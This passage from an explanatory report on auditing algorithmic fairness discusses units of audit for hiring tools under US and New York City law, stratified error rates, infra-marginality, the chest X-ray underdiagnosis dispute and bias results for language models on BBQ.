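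An auditor who publishes a summary ratio should state whether it comes from pooled rates or from averaging, and which weights it uses.

### Occupation groups are still too broad

Grouping similar jobs seems a reasonable compromise between auditing 1,746 positions separately and pooling them all. Bommasani and colleagues tried this with the US government's standard occupation groups. The table gives their results for Black applicants. The counts in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

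| Occupation group | Positions tested | Average impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 34 | 0.873 | 5 |
| Business and financial operations | 115 | 0.834 | 16 |
| Computer and mathematical | 48 | 0.809 | 8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.646 | 2 |
| Legal | 11 | 0.821 | 2 |
| Sales | 64 | 0.937 | 2 |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.828 | 3 |
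| Other occupations | 26 | 0.843 | 0 |
| No occupation code | 425 | 0.838 | 44 |
| All | 772 | 0.839 | 82 |

Only architecture and engineering falls below 0.8, and it contains two of the 82 positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, one in six positions shows adverse impact, but the average is 0.809. For Asian applicants, architecture and engineering is again the only group below 0.8, at 0.790, with adverse impact in one of its ten positions.

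More than half of the positions have no occupation code, which limits what grouping by occupation can show. More broadly, two employers can hire for the same occupation with different models trained on different employees, so an average over the occupation may combine decisions that have little in common.

### The objection that applicants differ

A vendor could object that a total over many positions is a better test of whether its system is biased, because the people who apply for any one position are not a random sample of their groups. If the Black applicants for one analyst job are less suited to it than the White applicants, an accurate model will recommend a smaller share of them. Such differences could favour one group in one job and another group in the next, in which case the total would average them out.

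The trouble is that a total averages out real local bias in the same way. It can't show which of the two has disappeared.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that they had no independent measure of the applicants' suitability or of how well the models picked good employees. They reply that adverse impact doesn't depend on either. It is a difference in results, and that difference can be enough to open an investigation without any evidence about qualifications. It doesn't establish that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the job justifies the screening. The study also could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served the same business need.

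The way pymetrics built its models is another reason to audit single positions. Each classifier favours applicants who play the games like the employees the client selected as examples, so a gap may reflect a difference in relevant abilities or who already worked there. An auditor can investigate this for one position by examining the example employees and how they perform, but a vendor-wide total mixes the examples of 156 employers.

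Testing models in advance does not remove the need to audit their use. The vendor aimed to remove disparities from each model, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained in training to avoid adverse impact. Even so, the deployed data showed gaps among real applicants, who may differ from the people in the vendor's tests.

### The job as the unit in US law

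US employment law favours the single job as the unit of audit. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026).

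Federal agencies set out how to measure adverse impact in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The Guidelines make the "user" of a test, usually the employer, responsible for measurement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each user is to keep records that disclose the impact of its tests and other selection procedures. Bommasani and colleagues cite a related provision that applies the analysis to each job separately. They argue that a standard designed to identify discrimination by a single employer is misapplied, or at least incompletely applied, when an auditor uses it on a vendor's combined data.

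Selection for a job usually has several stages. Under the Guidelines, the agencies originally would not normally examine the individual stages if the whole process showed no adverse impact, although the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allowed them to in unusual circumstances. Employers used this as the basis for a "bottom-line" defence, arguing that what mattered was who got the job in the end.

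The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required employees to pass a written exam to be considered for permanent posts as supervisors. Of 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, about 68% of the rate for the 259 White candidates. Black employees who had failed sued the state. The state then promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the White candidates, giving White candidates an impact ratio of 0.59.

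These figures imply that the state promoted about 42% of the Black candidates who had passed, compared with 17% of the White ones, which more than offset the disparity from the first stage. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the state made the promotions about a month before the trial, using what the Court of Appeals had described as an affirmative-action programme.

The Court held, five to four, that the final result neither prevented the employees from bringing a case nor gave the state a defence. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects the individual's opportunity to compete, and that an employer can't make up for discrimination against some employees by favouring others of the same race. Justice Powell replied in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a court should judge it by what happened to the group.

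*Teal* concerned stages of selection for one job. The Court did not decide whether an employer may offset a gap in one job with a good result in another, or whether a vendor may do so across its clients. But the majority's reasoning fits those cases at least as well. In the invented example, a clerk rejected by employer X gains nothing from employer Y's equal treatment of packers.

The ruling also affects how an auditor should treat a recommendation. Failing Connecticut's examination ended a candidate's chances. A pymetrics score has the same effect if the employer rejects everyone below the threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues think this was very likely because positions received an average of 2,404 applications. But they could not observe the employers' final decisions, and some clients received grades on a scale of three or five levels instead of a yes or no. An auditor should find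 out which grades led to rejection before deciding what counts as selection.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Disparate impact law remains in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

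On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines. The office objects that the guidelines create liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent, which pressures employers to consider race. According to the passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the office would treat unequal results as a way to uncover intentional discrimination, with liability only where those results strongly suggest it.

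The Justice Department said in a statement the same day that an employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. It said a claimant would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal results, and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer with less inequality. A vendor-wide total helps little with either task, so even under this narrower reading of the law, a claimant needs figures for the particular job and screening step.

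The opinion is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that it doesn't amend Title VII and that private lawsuits and state-law claims can continue. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only on the EEOC, which had requested it.

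The Guidelines may not last much longer. The EEOC intends to rescind their interpretive parts, according to the law firm Seyfarth, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review. No final rescission had been reported by early December 2026. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports that the Commission already voted in October to rescind related guidance, issued in 2012, on applicants with criminal records.

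Bommasani and colleagues write that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation. The law allows this, but a federal investigation on that basis is now unlikely. An employer in the United States still has reason to measure adverse impact by job, because its applicants can sue and state agencies can act.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has a law specifically about hiring tools, and its guidance permits a much broader unit of audit. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit, and requires them to notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Employers must repeat the audit every year and publish the results. The audits measure impact ratios by race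 and sex, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

City guidance lets a vendor collect past selection data from several employers and give it to an auditor. Bommasani and colleagues found that the official worked example appears to merge all of this data across positions and employers. An employer may rely on a merged audit if it contributed its own data or has not used the tool before. In the invented example, employer X could therefore meet the requirement by publishing the vendor's ratio of 0.91, and an applicant for the clerk job would not learn about the 0.60 ratio. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that this may contradict the city's guidance.

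Many applicants may not see even a merged figure, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software falls under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem of employer discretion soon after enforcement began. If an employer publishes no audit, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

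The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. His office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would let applicants see more audits, but those audits could still combine data from several employers.

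### Drawing the boundary around a job

For a hiring tool, the best default unit is one job at one employer, since that is where applicants compete with one another and where someone can change the outcome. One job may include many vacancies. Suppose employer X recruits its clerks through 20 branches, and ten members of each group apply to each branch. If every branch recommends five applicants from group A and three from group B, the z-statistic in each branch is only 0.9, which isn't significant. With the branches combined, it is about 4.1. An auditor should combine vacancies that share the same work, model and threshold, and audit the others separately.

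The model matters because employers sometimes share one. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. If such a model shows a gap at one employer and none at another, the cause is probably a difference in who applied or where each employer set its threshold. A similar gap at both suggests a problem with the model, which only the vendor can correct.

A vendor-wide total is still worth calculating because it can reveal a small gap that occurs everywhere. If a vendor's models recommended 60% of group A and 51% of group B for every job, each job would have an impact ratio of 0.85. No job would fail the four-fifths rule, and the gap might not be statistically significant in jobs with few applicants. The gap would be clear across thousands of applications, and people in group B who applied for several jobs would face it each time.

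To make all these comparisons, the auditor needs records that identify the employer, job, model, threshold and selection stage for every decision. Vendors may resist, since this information can reveal their clients' hiring practices. The auditor can offer to replace employers' names with codes, which keeps the positions separate without identifying anyone. The main unit should be chosen in writing before anyone calculates a rate, because in the invented example both employer X and the vendor would have a reason to prefer a total to the figures for clerks.

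## Comparing error rates within strata

After choosing the unit of audit, an auditor with reliable outcome records can also compare error rates. Differences in error rates between groups can reverse when the data are stratified, just as differences in selection rates can. In this invented example, a bank's classifier flags accounts for suspected fraud. The bank later investigates every account, so it knows which were legitimate and can calculate false positive rates.

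| | Group A: flagged / legitimate | Group B: flagged / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 32 / 100 (32%) | 120 / 400 (30%) |
| Established accounts | 24 / 400 (6%) | 5 / 100 (5%) |
| Total | 56 / 500 (11.2%) | 125 / 500 (25%) |

The classifier flags group B's legitimate accounts less often than group A's in both strata, but more than twice as often overall. New accounts make up 80% of B's legitimate accounts and 20% of A's, and the classifier wrongly flags new accounts at least five times as often as established ones. If both groups had the same mix, half new and half established, the overall rates would be 19% for A and 17.5% for B. In the Kitagawa decomposition, the difference in composition contributes +15.3 points to the 13.8-point gap, and the differences in rates within strata contribute −1.5 points.

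The pooled figures still describe a real burden, since the classifier flags a quarter of group B's honest customers and about a ninth of group A's. The stratified figures point the auditor to the high false positive rate for new accounts in both groups.

### How base rates enter the weights

A pooled false positive rate is calculated only from legitimate accounts, and a pooled false negative rate only from fraudulent ones. The weight of each stratum in a group's pooled rate therefore depends on the share of the group's accounts that fall in that stratum and on the base rate, which is the share of those accounts that are fraudulent.

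Suppose the bank runs the classifier on accounts that have already raised suspicion, so many of them are fraudulent. Each group has 200 new and 200 established accounts. In both groups, the classifier flags 30% of legitimate new accounts and 5% of legitimate established ones, and it misses 10% of fraudulent new accounts and 40% of fraudulent established ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
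| Fraudulent new accounts | 100 / 200 | 20 / 200 |
| Fraudulent established accounts | 20 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Pooled false positive rate | 39 / 280 (13.9%) | 59 / 280 (21.1%) |
| Pooled false negative rate | 18 / 120 (15%) | 42 / 120 (35%) |

Group B has higher overall rates of both false alarms and missed fraud, although the classifier performs identically for the two groups in each stratum and the groups have the same mix of accounts. B has more false alarms because its legitimate accounts are mostly new, and false alarms are common among new accounts. It has more missed fraud because its fraudulent accounts are mostly established, and the classifier misses more fraud among established accounts.

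An auditor who checked only that the groups had the same mix of accounts would wrongly rule out a composition effect. To avoid this, the auditor needs the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group in each stratum. The common mix for standardising false positive rates should come from all the legitimate accounts, flagged or not, and the mix for false negative rates should come from all the fraudulent accounts.

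*Precision*, the share of flagged cases that have the condition, is weighted differently again. Each stratum is weighted by its share of the group's flagged cases, so the weights depend partly on the classifier's decisions.

### Unequal error rates from the best possible predictor

Splitting accounts into new and established still leaves customers with very different risks in each stratum. Even a perfect measure of risk would not make the error rates equal. Suppose a classifier assigns every customer their true probability of fraud, which is either 10% or 60%, and flags everyone above 50%, regardless of group. Each group has 1,000 customers.

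| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers at 10% risk | 900 | 700 |
| Customers at 60% risk | 100 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 40 / 850 (4.7%) | 120 / 750 (16%) |
| False negative rate | 90 / 150 (60%) | 70 / 250 (28%) |

The bank's predictions are as good as the available information allows, and it applies the same threshold to everyone. The error rates differ because each is an average over people with different risks, and more of group B's customers are above the threshold. To equalise the error rates, the bank would have to use different thresholds for the two groups or make its predictions worse.

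This can happen even when the groups have the same base rate. If all 1,000 customers in a third group had a 15% risk, the group would have the same overall fraud rate as group A. The classifier would flag none of them, so the false positive rate would be zero and the false negative rate 100%.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analyse the same difficulty in police searches. An *outcome test* compares how often decisions turn out to be right across groups. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test for lending, and it has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*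 (2024).

In their example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers apply the same standard to both groups, searching everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time, and searches of Black drivers succeed 50% of the time. This effect, called *infra-marginality*, occurs because the success rate is an average over everyone searched, not just drivers at the margin of the threshold.

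Simoiu and colleagues also show that search rates and success rates alone are not enough to determine which group faces the harsher standard. They construct two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of those of blue drivers. In the first, officers search red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, so red drivers face the harsher standard. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so blue drivers face the harsher standard. The blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the second situation, which makes it easier to distinguish those who carry contraband from those who don't.

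Their solution, the *threshold test*, estimates each group's risk distribution and threshold together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. Many combinations of risk distribution and threshold would fit the same rates, so the method has to assume a shape for the distributions and how they vary between departments.

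An auditor can usually look up a classifier's threshold, but still needs to check whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. If the classifier overestimates group B's risk, the same threshold is in effect stricter for B.

Infra-marginality also depends on what information the classifier has. A bank that knows little about group B's customers may assign them all medium risks, while better records would separate the honest from the dishonest. The error rates could then be the best possible with the bank's current data, even though the bank could improve them by getting better records.

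### What can explain a performance gap

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines when an auditor can attribute a performance gap between groups to a particular difference between them. In the paper, a variable "explains" a gap if performance becomes equal once the groups have the same distribution of that variable. The paper considers three candidates: the inputs the model uses, the true label (whether the person really has the condition) and the model's score.

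The answer depends on how the groups differ. Under *covariate shift*, the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in either group. For example, one group might have more new accounts, while a new account with a given history is equally risky in both. Under *label shift*, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both groups, as do people without it. For example, fraud might be more common in one group, while fraudulent accounts have the same mix of features in both.

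The table gives their results for a model that predicts as well as its information allows.

| How the groups differ | Explains the gap if the model doesn't know the group | Explains the gap if the model knows the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs or score | Inputs or score |
| Label shift | True label | Score |
| Other differences, or a mixture | None of the three | Score |

Stratifying by inputs works under covariate shift because a model without group information gives everyone with the same inputs the same score. Those people also have the same chance of the outcome, so the model performs equally well for them in either group. Under label shift, fraudulent accounts have the same spread of inputs in both groups, and therefore the same spread of scores. The same is true of legitimate accounts.

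Under label shift, a model that doesn't take group membership as an input has the same false positive and false negative rates in every group, even if prevalence differs. An auditor who finds unequal rates therefore can't explain them by prevalence alone. A difference in prevalence can still cause gaps in accuracy and precision, because those metrics combine people with and without the condition.

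The score column has a different meaning. If the model is the best possible one for each group, a score of 30% means a 30% chance of the outcome in every group, and performance is equal across groups among people with the same score. A model with this property, called *sufficiency*, can still have unequal error rates, as did the fraud classifier whose scores matched everyone's true risk.

Pfohl and colleagues single out the case where group membership can be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs. A model then behaves much as it would if group membership were an input, and controlling for the inputs is enough to explain the gap, whatever its cause. This result offers limited reassurance, because hardly anyone in one group has a counterpart in the other with the same inputs.

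### The weighted test

To check an explanation, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's performance with that of the whole population, after giving the population the same mix of the control variable as the group:

*T for a group = the group's performance − the whole population's performance, reweighted to the group's mix*

Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of the control variable belongs to the group. If the variable explains the gap, T should differ from zero only by chance.

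With the bank's first table, the calculation for group B's false positive rate has three steps:

1. Find the rate for both groups together in each stratum. The classifier flags 152 of 500 legitimate new accounts (30.4%) and 29 of 500 established ones (5.8%).
2. Weight these by group B's mix of legitimate accounts. This gives 0.8 × 30.4% + 0.2 × 5.8% = 25.5%.
3. Subtract the result from B's actual rate of 25%. T is about −0.5 points.

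The 13.8-point gap has almost disappeared. The method resembles the 1975 Berkeley analysis, which calculated how many women each department would have admitted at the department's overall rate. However, T understates the difference between the groups because group B is part of its own benchmark population and holds 80% of the legitimate new accounts. Comparing B directly with A's rates at B's mix gives −1.8 points. Pfohl and colleagues chose their version because its weights always lie between 0 and 1, whereas methods that divide by a small probability can give a few people very large weights.

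When the control variable is a long list of inputs, an auditor can't just count the cases in each stratum and needs a second model to estimate each case's probability of belonging to each group. The choice of control variable also changes what T tests. Controlling for the score tests sufficiency, while controlling for the inputs of a model that isn't given the group tests whether group membership adds information about the outcome beyond those inputs.

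In a simulation, Pfohl and colleagues generated 70,000 cases for each kind of difference between groups, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. The results generally matched the theory. Controlling for inputs removed the gap in average prediction error only under covariate shift or when the inputs nearly identified the group. Controlling for the true label removed the gap only under label shift, and only for models without group information. Adding group membership to a model's inputs usually improved its predictions outside covariate shift. But it often raised either sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the model classifies correctly) or specificity (the same share for people without the condition) while lowering the other.

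They then used US census survey data from California for two prediction tasks. The first was whether a person earned more than $50,000, which was true of 50.4% of White people in the data and 20.0% of Hispanic people. The second was whether someone on a low income had public health insurance, with rates ranging from 28.6% for Asian people to 50.7% for Black people. Race and ethnicity added little to the income predictions but improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. Controlling for the inputs generally did not explain the performance differences in the insurance task, but it explained more of them in the income task.

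An auditor of the insurance model therefore could not dismiss its performance gaps as the result of different inputs. Among people with the same recorded inputs, the chance of being insured differed by group, so the predictions of a model without group membership as an input would be systematically wrong for some groups.

### How a poor model can pass

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a controlled comparison can miss a badly fitted model. Under covariate shift, any model that doesn't use group membership performs the same across groups for people with the same inputs, even if its predictions are poor. If it does worst on inputs that are common in one group, that group suffers most of the errors, yet controlling for the inputs makes the gap disappear.

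The bank's classifier may have this fault. It wrongly flags about 30% of new accounts in both groups, perhaps because the developers had few new accounts to train it on. If a better model reduced this to 10% for both groups and left the error rates for established accounts unchanged, group B's pooled rate would fall from 25% to 9% and the gap from 13.8 points to 2.2. An auditor would miss this possible improvement in the stratified comparison, which measures only the difference between the groups in each stratum. The auditor should also check whether the error rate in a stratum is higher than it needs to be, for instance by comparing the classifier with one trained on more data from that stratum.

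Controlling for the score has the same weakness. A lender could replace detailed information about applicants with the average default rate in their neighbourhood. Its scores might be correct on average for each group, even though the lender denied loans to people in poorer areas who could have repaid them.

All these tests also assume that the records represent the people the classifier will be used on, but many records don't. For example, a bank that investigates only some accounts learns only whether those accounts are fraudulent. If the chance of an investigation depends on both group and actual fraud, a score that passes the test in the records may fail among all customers. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that in such cases neither ordinary subgroup comparisons nor controlled ones are necessarily valid without explicit assumptions about how cases entered the data. Their tests also don't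 show whether a variable is a suitable control, which depends on whether it is, for example, a mediator or a collider.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

A dispute over medical imaging shows how much these choices matter. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public collections totaling about 708,000 X-rays. They focused on the label "no finding", which means the scan shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy, so they called the false positive rate the *underdiagnosis rate*.

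MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, is the only one of the three with data on race and insurance. There, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was also higher for women and younger patients in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. In the third collection, from a research hospital that selects its patients, the rate was higher for men and patients over 80.

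Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis (failure to clear healthy patients). They took this as a sign that the models were selectively calling patients in these groups healthy, because random errors would have raised both rates.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences between the patient groups could produce the same pattern. The models used a single threshold for everyone, but in CheXpert "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and 14% to 21% of women under 40. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

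The objection to the inverse pattern is sound. The fraud classifier whose scores matched everyone's true risk also had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for one group, though its scores were unbiased. But the result on label shift shows that a difference in prevalence alone doesn't produce this pattern. If sick patients' features had the same distribution in every group, a model with no information about group membership would miss the same share of sick patients in each group.

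One plausible explanation is that the groups have different mixes of diseases. The patients whom the models missed were more likely than sick patients in general to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the part of MIMIC-CXR that a later study used, pleural effusion appears in about 27% of Black patients' abnormal scans and 38% of White patients'. If effusions are easier to detect, Black patients will have a higher pooled underdiagnosis rate even if the model detects each disease equally well in both groups. Disease would then have the same role as account age in the bank example.

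Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test labels might be wrong. Suppose doctors recorded 20 of a group's 100 sick patients as healthy. A model that correctly identified all 100 would appear to make 20 errors, while one that copied the doctors' mistakes would appear perfect. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its "no finding" label agreed only moderately with radiologists' own annotations. Mislabeling is a serious problem for measuring bias, but it doesn't readily explain the reported gap. The 20 apparent errors would count as overdiagnosis, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in the underserved groups.

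In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested the composition explanation directly by resampling the test scans so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The threshold gave a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. The table shows the rates before and after resampling.

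| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Underdiagnosis rate, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 71% → 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% → 85% | 84% → 82% | 79% → 80% |

For "no finding", the racial gap disappears in CheXpert, and in MIMIC-CXR the gap between Black and White patients shrinks from six points to one. The original gaps also stayed about the same when Glocker and colleagues tested each dataset with a model trained on the other, which suggests that the test patients mattered more than the training data.

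The gap for pleural effusion remains. In CheXpert, the models were also slightly worse at ranking Black patients' scans by likelihood of effusion, so no change of threshold would fully remove the disadvantage. In MIMIC-CXR, they ranked Black patients' scans at least as well as other patients', which suggests that the gap there comes from the shared threshold.

The original error rates still matter after resampling. In MIMIC-CXR, a sick Black patient had a 25% chance of a false all-clear, compared with 19% for a White patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that differences in prevalence don't excuse such gaps. If Black patients have a higher rate partly because they are younger, the models' poor performance on younger patients still needs correcting. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports differences of around 20%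 in underdiagnosis between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 in MIMIC-CXR.

Later studies have examined the two remaining possible causes, labels and thresholds, more closely. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy in the training data, then tested the models on correct labels. When the images revealed little about group membership, performance did not fall significantly, because the models learned the right pattern from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, the models performed worse on the mislabelled group. Models can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, so biased diagnoses in training data are a real danger.

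It is less clear how biased the diagnoses are. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed at similar, generally low rates across groups and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the disparities. However, measuring disagreement would not reveal a bias that the radiologists shared.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes how William Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing separate thresholds for different X-ray views. Setting thresholds by view is a useful alternative to setting them by race, since a hospital knows the view of every scan. The paper itself compares groups within the same hospital, view and age band, and attributes the differences to a shared threshold.

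Training first on synthetic X-rays can also narrow the gap. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, it reduced the difference between the most and least underdiagnosed combinations of sex and race from 26.0 to 21.0 points in MIMIC-CXR, and from 12.3 to 9.9 in CheXpert. These figures compare only the two extreme groups and don't control for age or disease, so they aren't comparable with the resampled figures.

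Stratifying by demographics may also fail to identify the patients for whom a model works worst. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) studied a model that detects an enlarged heart and found only slight differences between recorded subgroups, in which 10% to 24% of patients had the condition. When an algorithm grouped scans by the features the model had learned, the share with the condition ranged from 8% to 61% across subgroups.

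### Language models in ambiguous contexts

The total can also improve while one stratum gets worse. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for bias related to other traits. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half the questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't give enough information to choose between the people it mentions, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include the missing information, and the right answer is one of the people.

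The training rewarded the models for preferring correct answers to incorrect ones on gender questions. Afterward, accuracy on both kinds of question combined rose for every trait in every model. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Combining the two kinds of question hid differences that are visible in the results for questions about physical appearance.

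| | All questions | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

All three models improved on clear questions, but their accuracy on ambiguous ones fell by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points. Llama's accuracy also fell by 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and by 4.0 points on those about disability.

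Paraschou and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, but under the narrower definition it is cancellation, because the larger gain on clear questions outweighs the loss in the other stratum. Composition played only a small part. Mistral gave more answers in the required format after training, especially to clear questions, which slightly changed the weights. With equal weights, its gain on physical appearance would have been 7.1 points instead of 6.4.

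An auditor who separates out the ambiguous questions can still miss the damage by averaging over traits. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose in all three models, by 2.8 points for Mistral, 3.7 for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen. Qwen's figure is probably too high. The table of ambiguous results lists its accuracy on questions about transgender people before training as 83.3%, but that is the figure for ambiguous and clear questions combined. Since accuracy on the clear half was 70.4%, the ambiguous figure must have been about 96.3%, which reduces Qwen's average gain to about 1.8 points. The same table contains an impossible p-value of 1.611, so the significance tests for Qwen may be unreliable. The declines for Mistral and Llama on physical appearance are much larger and don't depend on that table.

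The implications of the declines in accuracy for fairness are less certain. Before training, Mistral often did not choose a person even when the text gave the answer. Afterwards it chose more readily, which raised accuracy on clear questions and lowered it on ambiguous ones, much as moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question is an unsupported guess about a person, but accuracy doesn't show whether the guess follows the stereotype or goes against it. An auditor could find out by counting the wrong answers of each kind before and after training.

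## Working out the causal role of the conditioning variable

The invented employer with a warehouse and an office recommended 50% of group A and 36% of group B, although both groups had a rate of 60% in one stratum and 20% in the other. Whether the equal rates clear the classifier depends on how applicants came to be in each stratum. At least three stories fit the same counts:

- The strata are home regions, and the groups are religions. Where people grow up influences their religion, and the classifier marks down applicants who live far from work. Most of group B lives in the distant region.
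- The strata are departments, and recruiters steer group B towards the office, which has few vacancies.
- The strata are a "strong" pool and a "weak" pool. An earlier screening step sorted applicants by a skill that nobody recorded, and it set a higher bar for group B.

If the strata are regions, the auditor should compare applicants within each region, and the equal rates show that religion itself makes no difference. If they are departments, comparing within each department leaves out the steering, which produced the entire gap. If they are pools, and the two groups started out equally skilled, the members of group B in each pool are on average more skilled than those of group A, so equal rates are a sign that the classifier treats group B worse.

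No test on the counts can distinguish between these causal explanations, so the auditor has to find out what happened first, who assigned people to the strata, and what they took into account.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In the table below, an arrow means "influences".

| Role | Example | Effect of stratifying |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | religion ← home region → decision | Removes the part of the gap that comes from region |
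| Mediator | group → department → decision | Removes the effect of group membership that runs through department |
| Collider | group → pool ← skill → decision | Creates an association between group and skill, which can hide a gap or produce one |

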